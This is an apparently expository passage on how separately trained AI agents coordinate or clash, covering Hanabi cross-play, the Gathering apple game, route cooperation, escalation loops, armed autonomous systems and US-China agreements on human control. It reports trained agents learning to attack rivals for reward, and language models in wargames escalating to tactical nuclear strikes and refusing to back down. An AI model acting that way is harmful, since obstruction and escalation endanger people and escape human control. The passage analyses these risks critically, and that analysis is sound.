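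Two companies in one warehouse are in a similar position, and their landlord could start such a scheme without new laws. The landlord knows which robots belong to which tenant and can shut out a robot that ignores the result. A road authority would need a register of owners and the power to exclude vehicles. No authority could enforce the bids in orbit.

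## Separately trained programs that must share or compete

Where no landlord or road authority can run an auction, an operator can let its robots learn from experience how to deal with other machines. Robots usually train with copies of themselves, so they learn to share a corridor with their own fleet. A rival's robots, trained separately, may have learned an incompatible way to share one.

### How training creates private conventions

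In reinforcement learning, the method behind Gran Turismo Sophy, a program estimates the reward each action will bring. After trying an action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case another is better.

Suppose two delivery robots from one company keep meeting head-on in a corridor, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they block each other and get 0. Each robot estimates the reward for each side, starting at 0, and after every meeting moves its estimate for the side it chose a tenth of the way towards the reward it got. If both choose left at the first meeting, their estimates for left rise to 0.1 while those for right stay at 0, so both now prefer left. After 20 successful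 meetings, their estimates for left have reached 0.88.

One company's robots may learn to keep left when passing each other, while a second company's happen to start on the right and settle there. Each company's robots pass each other perfectly in its own tests, but a robot from one fleet will block a robot from the other every time they meet.

Researchers detect this by comparing two scores. A self-play score is the average reward when programs work with the partners they trained with. A cross-play score is the average when they work with partners from a separate training run. For a game with two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of runs 1 and 2 as

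½ (J₁₂ + J₂₁),

where J₁₂ is the average total reward when the first player comes from run 1 and the second from run 2, and J₂₁ is the reverse. In the corridor example, the self-play score is 1. Over many pairs of companies, the cross-play score averages ½, because half the pairs happen to have settled on the same side.

### Hanabi and the levers

The classic demonstration uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Programs that train together learn to give hints a second meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" tells the partner to play its leftmost card.

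In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used a leading method of the time to train 12 programs to play the cooperative card game Hanabi. The programs averaged 23.97 points when they played with their own training partners, but only 2.52 when they were paired with one another. In one pairing, a program hinted a certain colour to get its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner treated the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

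Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training programs to work well with unfamiliar partners on the first attempt. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. Both players score 1 point if they pick the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pick the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. Two programs trained together will settle on one of the nine and score 1. But programs trained separately can't tell which of the nine the other has settled on, so they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both picked the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

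Other-Play is a training method that finds such choices. The designers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways to swap labels without changing anything important. In each practice game, the method shuffles those labels separately for each player. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so one player's blue may be the other's red, and the players can't learn to use "blue" to mean "play your first card".

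| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or still unknown. This probably helped by encouraging the programs to act on what they knew about the cards.

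Other-Play blocks only the conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. One program trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Programs can also base conventions on ranks. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an Other-Play program that hints "3" when its partner draws a red 3 and the red 1 and 2 are already on the table. The partner assumes the card is playable and plays it.

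Other-Play can't solve the corridor example, because left and right are equivalent and no third option stands out. Two robots trained with it that each chose a side once would still block each other half the time. They need something outside the game, such as a law specifying which side to keep to.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two programs, their best Other-Play program and a leading program trained by self-play alone, without telling them how either worked. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play program and 85% with the self-play program.

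### What it costs to give up conventions

A program without private conventions may do worse when paired with copies of itself. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play programs averaged 23.98 in self-play (with copies of themselves) and 17.36 in cross-play (with separately trained partners). At its most basic level, the paper's own method uses no conventions and scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play.

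The second method gains 3.05 points in each game with a stranger but loses 3.46 in each game with a familiar partner, so it raises a company's average only if more than about 53% of its games are with strangers. An operator whose robots mostly meet their own fleet therefore has a reason to keep its private conventions, even if it has nothing against its competitors.

Another weakness of most cross-play tests is that researchers run one piece of code several times from different random starting points, whereas rival companies would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues imitated separately written code by making 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of neural network and how the learning rate changed during training. They trained each version eight times on Yokai, another cooperative game, and dropped the 11 versions that played too poorly even with their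 own partners.

Programs from separate training runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and programs from different versions averaged 4.85. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the first figure is uncertain by about 0.28 either way, so the test could have missed a small penalty for mixing versions. This is the best recent evidence that two companies could agree on a training method, write the software separately and still produce compatible programs. But the test covers one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions. The result would also apply only if rivals agreed on a method.

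### Two driving customs and one ambulance

Hammond and colleagues showed that language models sharing a road can get bad results when their conventions clash. They gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, additional training. One copy learned the US custom of moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned to move left, which the researchers describe as the Indian custom. Both were trained on questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote and people checked.

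In each simulated scene, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A model that can interpret images described the scene to both drivers, and each chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The researchers counted a failure if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance. This happened in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5%. When the drivers were two copies of GPT-3.5 without the special training, it happened in 2 of 40.

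The researchers gave the models contradictory rules, so the high failure rate is unsurprising and doesn't predict how often real cars would fail. They also report no runs with two US-trained models, which would show whether the special training itself caused some failures. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that real cars use complex sensors and steer continuously instead of choosing from a few actions in words.

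A single message could have solved the problem, because when all parties want the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust, since nobody gains by lying. That requires a shared channel and enough time, and both may be missing when an ambulance is close behind. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but warn that greater ability may make the outcome worse when the parties want different things.

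### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, studied what programs learn when their interests conflict. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), they trained two programs in a game called Gathering. Each program earned 1 point for every apple it collected, and each apple grew back after a fixed time. A program could also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits removed the other program from the game for a set period but earned no points.

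The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed away. After training the programs for 40 million steps, they measured how often each one fired while both were in the game. The programs fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a player can collect at most 10 apples in 100 steps, and collects none during the 20 steps it needs to aim and fire twice. The last two columns give its net gain or loss in apples from attacking.

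| Apples grown per 100 steps | Each player's share | One player alone | Gain if removal lasts 10 steps | Gain if removal lasts 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 | −0.4 | +3.2 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

With 30 apples, a player already collects as many as it can, so it gains nothing by removing the other player. With only 8 apples, a long removal doubles its harvest for 100 steps.

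The programs were rewarded only for apples, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what the other was learning. They came to fire often because they estimated that more apples tended to follow, not out of hostility.

Changes to the programs support this explanation. Programs that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, which makes sense because the extra apples arrive only after the other player has gone. When apples were very plentiful, even these programs did not learn to attack. Programs with larger neural networks also fired more, and Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because aiming at a moving player is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, in which two wolves earned more by catching prey together, cooperation was the harder skill, and programs with larger networks cooperated more.

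A company could therefore train obstructive robots without intending to. If it rewarded its robots only for completed deliveries, and blocking a rival at a busy charger led to more deliveries, the robots could learn to block. The drone-racing planner described earlier also blocked its rival because doing so gave it an advantage. A penalty for obstruction could remove the incentive, but the company would have to think of adding one and be willing to accept fewer deliveries.

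### Why a rule may not be enough

The apple game often has a different structure from the passage game. Leibo and colleagues paired programs that had learned to be peaceful with programs that had learned to be aggressive, and measured how well each did. Where the results formed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In the standard payoffs below, the row player's points come first.

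| Prisoner's dilemma | Other is peaceful | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, a player who expects the other to advance prefers to yield, but in the apple game, a player who expects an attack prefers to attack too. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other with the beam, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. A right-of-way rule at a narrow passage needs little enforcement because nobody wants a collision, but a rule against firing the beam would need a referee who could punish players for breaking it.

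### Harvesting a common stock

In the first version of Gathering, each apple grew back regardless of how many others the players had picked, so overharvesting did no lasting damage. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) tests training methods on a later version, in which apples grow back at a rate proportional to the number of apples nearby. A player that picks every apple in a grove therefore also destroys the grove's future harvest.

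Suppose a grove holds 40 apples, and after each round a quarter of the remaining number grows back. If two robots take 4 each, 32 remain, 8 grow back, and they can continue forever. If one robot takes 8 while the other still takes 4, the grove holds 35 apples after regrowth, then about 29, 21 and 11. In the fifth round the greedy robot takes another 8, its partner takes what is left, and nothing grows back. The greedy robot has collected 40 apples in total. At 4 per round it would have needed ten rounds to collect that many, but it could have kept taking 4 in every round after that.

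A patient robot now has a reason to hold back, but only if its rival does the same, since the rival may take any apple it leaves on the tree. Most resources that robots share recover more easily from overuse. A lift is available again as soon as a robot leaves it, so overuse causes delays but doesn't destroy the lift. Low orbit is more like the grove, because debris from one collision can endanger every operator's satellites for a long time.

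### Cooperating for part of the way

Selfish robots may also cooperate without a referee if both save time by doing so. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) analyse two agents that travel to different destinations through a network of places. At some places, such as a gate that someone has to open, two agents get through faster together than one does alone, but the first to arrive may have to wait for the other. Each agent chooses its whole route in advance, based only on its own arrival time.

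Every equilibrium with cooperation provably has the same form. The agents travel separately to a meeting place, stay together for one continuous stretch, and then separate for good. Given the other's route, an agent does best to join at the first place it can reach in time to meet the other. Once they are together, neither gains by leaving and rejoining later.

Cooperation can break down over the decision to leave. In an invented example, robots A and B meet at the first of four gates. A robot takes 4 minutes longer to pass each gate alone than with the other robot. The table shows how long each robot takes to get from the meeting point to its destination, depending on the last gate they pass together.

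| Last gate together | A's time | B's time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21 min | 23 min |
| Second | 22 min | 21 min |
| Third | 20 min | 22 min |
| Fourth | 22 min | 20 min |

B would prefer to continue to the fourth gate, but A does best by leaving after the third. B would then pass the fourth gate alone and need 24 minutes, so it prefers to leave after the second, which would take 21. A would then need 24 minutes if it went through the third gate alone and 22 if it left after the second, so it leaves after the first and needs 21. B, now alone, needs 23. Both would have arrived a minute earlier if they had stayed together until the third gate.

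To avoid this, the agents may have to start cooperating later than they could, or detour around a gate where one of them would gain by leaving. Shedlezki and Agmon measure the extra travel time by comparing the agents' combined time in the best equilibrium with the lowest combined time possible if both followed a planner's instructions. In their simulations on grid maps, the gap was larger when cooperation saved more time at each place, and smaller when routes were longer.

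At least one equilibrium always exists, though in some cases it means both agents travel alone. An algorithm can find the useful equilibria quickly. With 20 places to cooperate, there are about a million possible combinations, but the algorithm needs to check at most one candidate for each place where cooperation could end, plus the option of travelling separately.

If there are several equilibria, one may suit A and another B, so the agents still have to agree on one. They could use a convention or a shared random signal, like the traffic light in the first section. The simulations compared several ways of choosing an equilibrium, including minimising the total time and protecting the agent that gained least. Each agent's travel time was nearly the same under all of them, so two companies would have little reason to argue about which to use. Disclosure would be a bigger concern for them,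 because the analysis assumes each agent knows the other's destination.

### Working with an unknown partner

Hanabi programs must play with an unfamiliar partner using only what they learned in training. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar partners and learns how they behave while working with them. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that joins an existing group to play football. Ad hoc teamwork is broader than zero-shot coordination because the partners may not have been trained to work with unfamiliar agents.

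One way for a robot to deal with an unfamiliar partner is to keep a list of the types it might meet and update the probability of each type after every observation. For example, a robot might start by assigning equal odds that an approaching machine is a left-keeper or a right-keeper. Left-keepers drift left in 80% of observations at this distance, and right-keepers do so in 30%. One drift to the left raises the probability of a left-keeper to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. The robot can then keep left too.

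This could solve the corridor example that Other-Play could not, if the robot has time to watch the other machine and has that machine's type on its list. But if both robots adapt at once, each may switch to the side the other has just left, and they will start dodging each other again.

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has tried this with physical machines. In its drop-in games, robots from different football teams played together on one side. They had the same rules and shared the goal of scoring for that side, so they were more like Hanabi players than rival delivery robots at a lift.

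### From simulation to robots

The card games, the driving test, the apple games and the route planning all ran in software. The problem of private conventions should carry over to physical robots, because it arises from who trains with whom. The scores won't carry over, because a Hanabi program receives each hint exactly and has a turn to itself, while a robot has to infer what another machine will do from noisy measurements as both keep moving. But a robot can often correct a wrong guess by stopping, whereas a Hanabi player can't take back a wrong card.

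Operators will also have to do most of the training in simulation. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need 46 days without a break to complete the 40 million steps of the apple experiments. Each company would probably build its own simulator, with its own assumptions about how other machines move, and those assumptions could also give the robots incompatible habits.

None of these experiments measured how programs trained by competing companies perform together, either in simulation or in a real building. A building owner could test this in simulation before the robots arrive. Changi General Hospital already requires traffic conflicts to be simulated before new robots start work. If each of its eight manufacturers supplied its control program in a form that others could run but not read, the hospital could calculate a cross-play score for each of the 28 pairs without any manufacturer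 revealing how its robots were trained.

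## Armed autonomous systems of rival states

Rival armed forces won't share their robots' control programs for a joint test, though a hospital can ask its suppliers to do so. Some of these military robots carry weapons, and when they meet, the main danger is escalation, in which each side answers the other's action with a stronger one. Escalation can start even if neither government wants a fight. Strategists call it accidental if nobody intended the act that set it off, such as a missile launch caused by a fault, and inadvertent if a side acted on purpose but didn't expect the other to treat the act as escalatory.

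### Escalation as a feedback loop

Suppose side A always answers with a fixed multiple a of the force of B's last action, and B answers with a multiple b of A's. An exchange, meaning one answer from each side, multiplies the level of force by ab. After n exchanges, a starting level x has become

x(ab)ⁿ.

The sequence grows if ab is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

| A's multiple | B's multiple | Product | Level after five exchanges, starting from 10 |
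|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 577 |

In the third row, B always answers with less force than it received, and the level still rises.

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove each other's prices up in a loop. The biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a reference work on developmental biology. According to his explanation, quoted in The Register (2011), the seller profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath slightly undercut bordeebook each day, but the product of the two multiples is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days.

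The higher price was $2,198,177.95 when Eisen first looked, according to his blog post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Ten more rounds of repricing brought it to $23,698,655.93, a peak that Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* dates to April 18. Someone at profnath then cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97. With the same multiples, the climb would have begun again the next day. To stop it permanently without a change to bordeebook's multiple, profnath would have had to set its price below 79% of bordeebook's.

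Unlike the sellers' pricing programs, commanders don't answer each move with a fixed multiple, and the two sides have no common scale for how much worse a warning shot is than a radar lock. Commanders can also ignore a provocation, telephone the other side or leave. But a navy can't undo the loss of a ship the way a seller can correct a price of $23 million. A commander who expects an attack may also strike first and skip several steps, whereas the programs reacted only to the last price.

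The model is still useful for showing how much misreading matters. Suppose both sides want to answer in exact proportion, but each overestimates the other's last action by 20%. Each side's multiple is then 1.2 in practice. The product of the two is 1.44, so five exchanges multiply the level by more than six.

### A crisis game with machines on both sides

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, explored this danger in a wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, in which people played the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis in East Asia. The countries' forces used AI widely, and the players could decide how much their systems did without human approval.

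The players signaled resolve through the levels of autonomy they chose. A fleet that fires automatically at intruders is like a driver in a game of chicken who visibly can't swerve. The threat works only if the other side learns of it in time and hasn't made the same commitment itself.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because attacking them would mean killing people. They expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. Each side must now judge how the other's machines will react, as well as how its leaders will. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists the new combinations as humans deterring machines, machines deterring humans,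 and machines deterring each other.

The game is weak evidence about how often any of this would happen, because it was a single exercise and the autonomous systems existed only as rules that people applied. Those rules determined how fast the machines reacted, so the result about speed follows partly from the game's design. The game can show how people use autonomy once they have it, and the use of settings as threats is the finding a planner would have been least likely to foresee. Wong and colleagues recommend more games, and checks on the escalatory potential of every new system and operating concept. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a RAND commentary by one of the report's contributors, warns that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate.

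### Too fast to stop

The case against armed autonomy rests largely on the speed of escalation. If each exchange multiplies the level of force by 1.2, a tenfold rise takes 13 exchanges. Officials have almost two weeks to notice and call a halt if exchanges happen once a day, but little more than two minutes if they happen every ten seconds.

A 2021 report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how states could end up in combat too fast for people to follow. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A state might hand control to machines only because it feared that its rival would do so first. Its leaders could then lose the ability to manage escalation, and the war would be harder to end. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank,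 reports that critics call the result a "flash war".

The second part of the argument is that autonomous weapons may misread signals. In a hypothetical example, a crewed patrol boat meets an armed drone boat that rates threats by distance and closing speed. The patrol boat's captain turns the gun away and slows down, which another captain would understand as a wish to avoid trouble. But the patrol boat is still getting closer, so the drone's threat rating keeps rising. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that even software that only advises commanders would be destabilising, because it takes the place of human empathy, creativity and intuition in decisions about force.

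People misread signals too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing. So it isn't obvious that a machine would misjudge more often than a frightened crew. The stronger part of the argument is that a person who misreads a signal usually acts once and then looks again, while two programs can repeat the same error at every exchange before anyone looks.

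The argument also lacks detail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council fears repeated fatal errors, but said in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster Voice of America, that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI mistake would start or prolong a war.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Governments find it easier to accept the loss of an uncrewed aircraft than the death of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike on Iranian targets and then cancelled it, saying that the likely 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by having national security professionals respond to the loss of an aircraft. Groups that lost a drone chose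 milder retaliation than groups that lost a crewed plane.

In the model, using uncrewed craft lowers the multiple with which a state responds. But states also have more reason to send craft to contested places when the craft are cheap and carry no crew, and Lin-Greenberg's players were more willing to do so. Suppose an encounter with a crewed craft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an exchange of fire, and one with an uncrewed craft has a 1 in 3,000 chance. If switching to uncrewed craft makes encounters five times as frequent, the total risk rises by two-thirds.

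This tolerance covers only the loss of a state's own machines. If an armed drone kills a rival's sailors, the rival has no reason to respond more leniently than if a person had killed them.

### Encounters between 2016 and 2026

The real cases so far are milder than the scenarios, and they involve much less autonomy.

| Encounter | How much was autonomous | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese navy takes a US underwater glider, South China Sea, December 2016 | The unarmed glider followed a programmed route | China returned it after five days |
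| Iranian ships take US sail-driven drone boats, Persian Gulf and Red Sea, August and September 2022 | The unarmed boats sailed themselves between points that people had set | Iran released them within about a day |
| Russian fighter hits a US MQ-9 Reaper, Black Sea, March 2023 | Very little, since a crew on the ground flew the drone | Protests and telephone calls, but no retaliation |
| Interceptor drones attack Russian drones over Ukraine, 2022 into 2026 | Usually a pilot steers the interceptor, and on some models software guides the last stretch | An arms race within a war that was already under way |

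On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters flew close to an American Reaper drone and dumped fuel in its path, and one of them struck its propeller. The American crew had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact, and the US military released video from the drone's camera. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. People made all the important decisions on both sides. If the Reaper had carried missiles and been programmed to respond to force with force, the Russian pilots could have started a fight without any American deciding to enter it.

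People on crewed ships resolved the seizures at sea. In the Persian Gulf, an Iranian support ship was towing a drone boat when an American patrol ship and a helicopter approached. The Iranian ship released the boat after about four hours. The drone boat had no way to free itself. This kept the incident calm, since Iran risked only an argument with the patrol ship's crew, but it also made the boat tempting to take.

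Ukraine is the only one of these cases in which machines attack machines in large numbers. In 2022, pilots of small camera drones began ramming enemy ones. By 2025, Ukrainian companies were making purpose-built interceptors for a few thousand dollars each to bring down long-range attack drones that cost Russia many times more. Many of those attack drones fly a programmed route and don't respond to interceptors, but Russia has fitted some reconnaissance drones with equipment that detects an approaching interceptor and starts an evasive turn. Russia also introduced faster, jet-powered attack drones. Engineers on each side took months to respond to the other's machines with better ones. Because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, nobody can tell whether a given interception made the war worse.

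There is no publicly known case of two armed machines facing each other with both free to choose targets and fire. The lack of a flash war so far is therefore little evidence of whether one could happen.

### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

Researchers have also simulated crises in which language models make the decisions. These experiments test the models' advice and political judgement, and they don't show how a program that steers a drone boat would behave.

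In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and could send messages to the others. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three settings, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

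All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to build up arms even without provocation. Nuclear strikes were rare. The models are now several generations old, and the most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which no government would sensibly use as an adviser. The scoring also gave escalation more weight than restraint. A threatening gesture added 4 points, a violent act 28 and a nuclear strike 60, while a step towards peace subtracted only 2. A country that made one threat and one peace offer a day would therefore look increasingly dangerous.

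In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear-armed rivals, two at a time, in 21 games. At each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes randomly replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one.

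At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave way or surrendered, although some reduced the level of violence for a time. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so a test without a deadline would have made it look safe.

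The objections are serious. A model in a game about nuclear rivals may act in whatever way fits the story, especially as no one dies. The 95% figure comes from only 21 games and three models, so it can't be used as an estimate for a real crisis. Surrender may also be a poor choice in a game that ends with a winner. Neither study had people play the same game, so it is unclear whether human players would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with national security experts, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular decisions.

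The deadline result bears most directly on armed machines, because it suggests that time pressure can change software's choices as well as people's.

### An agreement that assumes a crew

Rival states have limited dangerous encounters before without settling their disputes. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required both navies to follow the international collision rules for ships, stay clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The two navies met every year to review recent incidents. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. The agreement did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because each navy could see for itself whether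 the other complied.

The definitions in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement leave out uncrewed craft. "Aircraft" means manned military aircraft, and a warship must have a crew under naval discipline. On a literal reading, the duty of pilots to take great care when approaching the other side's aircraft didn't protect the US Reaper drone that crashed into the Black Sea in 2023 after Russian fighters intercepted it.

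In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents that would set rules for machines, as the 1972 agreement did for crews. It could set out how an armed drone boat should behave when a foreign vessel approaches, for example by first giving a warning at an agreed distance. States have a selfish reason to publish such rules, since a defensive response deters only those who know about it. But an opponent can also use a published rule to learn exactly how close it can come without consequences.

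Compliance would be harder to check than in 1972, because a navy can see a gun pointed at it but not the program in another navy's boat. It could only record how such boats behave and complain at the annual meeting, and a software update could make those records useless. Even so, such an agreement seems the most useful of the proposals for encounters at sea, because programmers on both sides would know what to expect before their machines meet.

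### Marking a machine as autonomous

Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous craft, for instance with a light or a flag. A foreign captain would then know that the vessel might not recognize a gesture and that sinking it would kill no one. Knowing that no one would die could calm a crisis or invite an attack. Iran and China both seized craft that obviously had no crew.

A mark would also have to be accurate. A navy might mark a crewed boat as autonomous to make its threats more believable, or leave a drone unmarked so that opponents would hesitate to seize it. A painted sign couldn't show changes in a system's autonomy, which the players in RAND's game adjusted during the crisis. A light showing the current setting would have given more information and made the setting a more effective threat.

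### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each use of force breaks the loop if that person has time to think. If a missile will reach a ship in 20 seconds and the operator needs 30 to assess it, the operator can't approve a shot in time to save the ship. Navies therefore already let close-range defensive guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

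A compromise would be to let each side's machines answer an attack once automatically, then require them to wait for a person. Even if each reply is 1.5 times as strong as the attack it answers, the level of force rises from 10 to 22.5 and stops there, compared with 577 after five exchanges without the cap. The side that waits might lose more machines in the meantime, but that loss is easier to accept when no one is aboard.

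The United States and China have moved towards a general principle of human control over military AI. The day after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone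 would monitor it.

The biggest gap in the understanding, as Bessent described it, is the word "major". A dangerous encounter between two drone boats would begin with minor actions, such as a blocked path or a warning shot, and the understanding lets the machines decide on those.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi had already agreed on a way to warn each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that after their September summit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for this purpose and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes a statement from China's commerce ministry that officials had by then held a first session of the dialogue and planned another before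 the end of November.

Experts' examples of what the channel would carry have little to do with armed robots. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentions an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff.

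As far as the public record shows, little of this was in place by late November. On November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have announced that the channel is working.

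At the September summit, the United States and China also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This less noticed agreement may matter more for drones and warships than the AI safety channel. Commanders can't call each other in time to interrupt a two-minute exchange of fire, but they can explain that the first shot was a fault before people decide whether to fire again.
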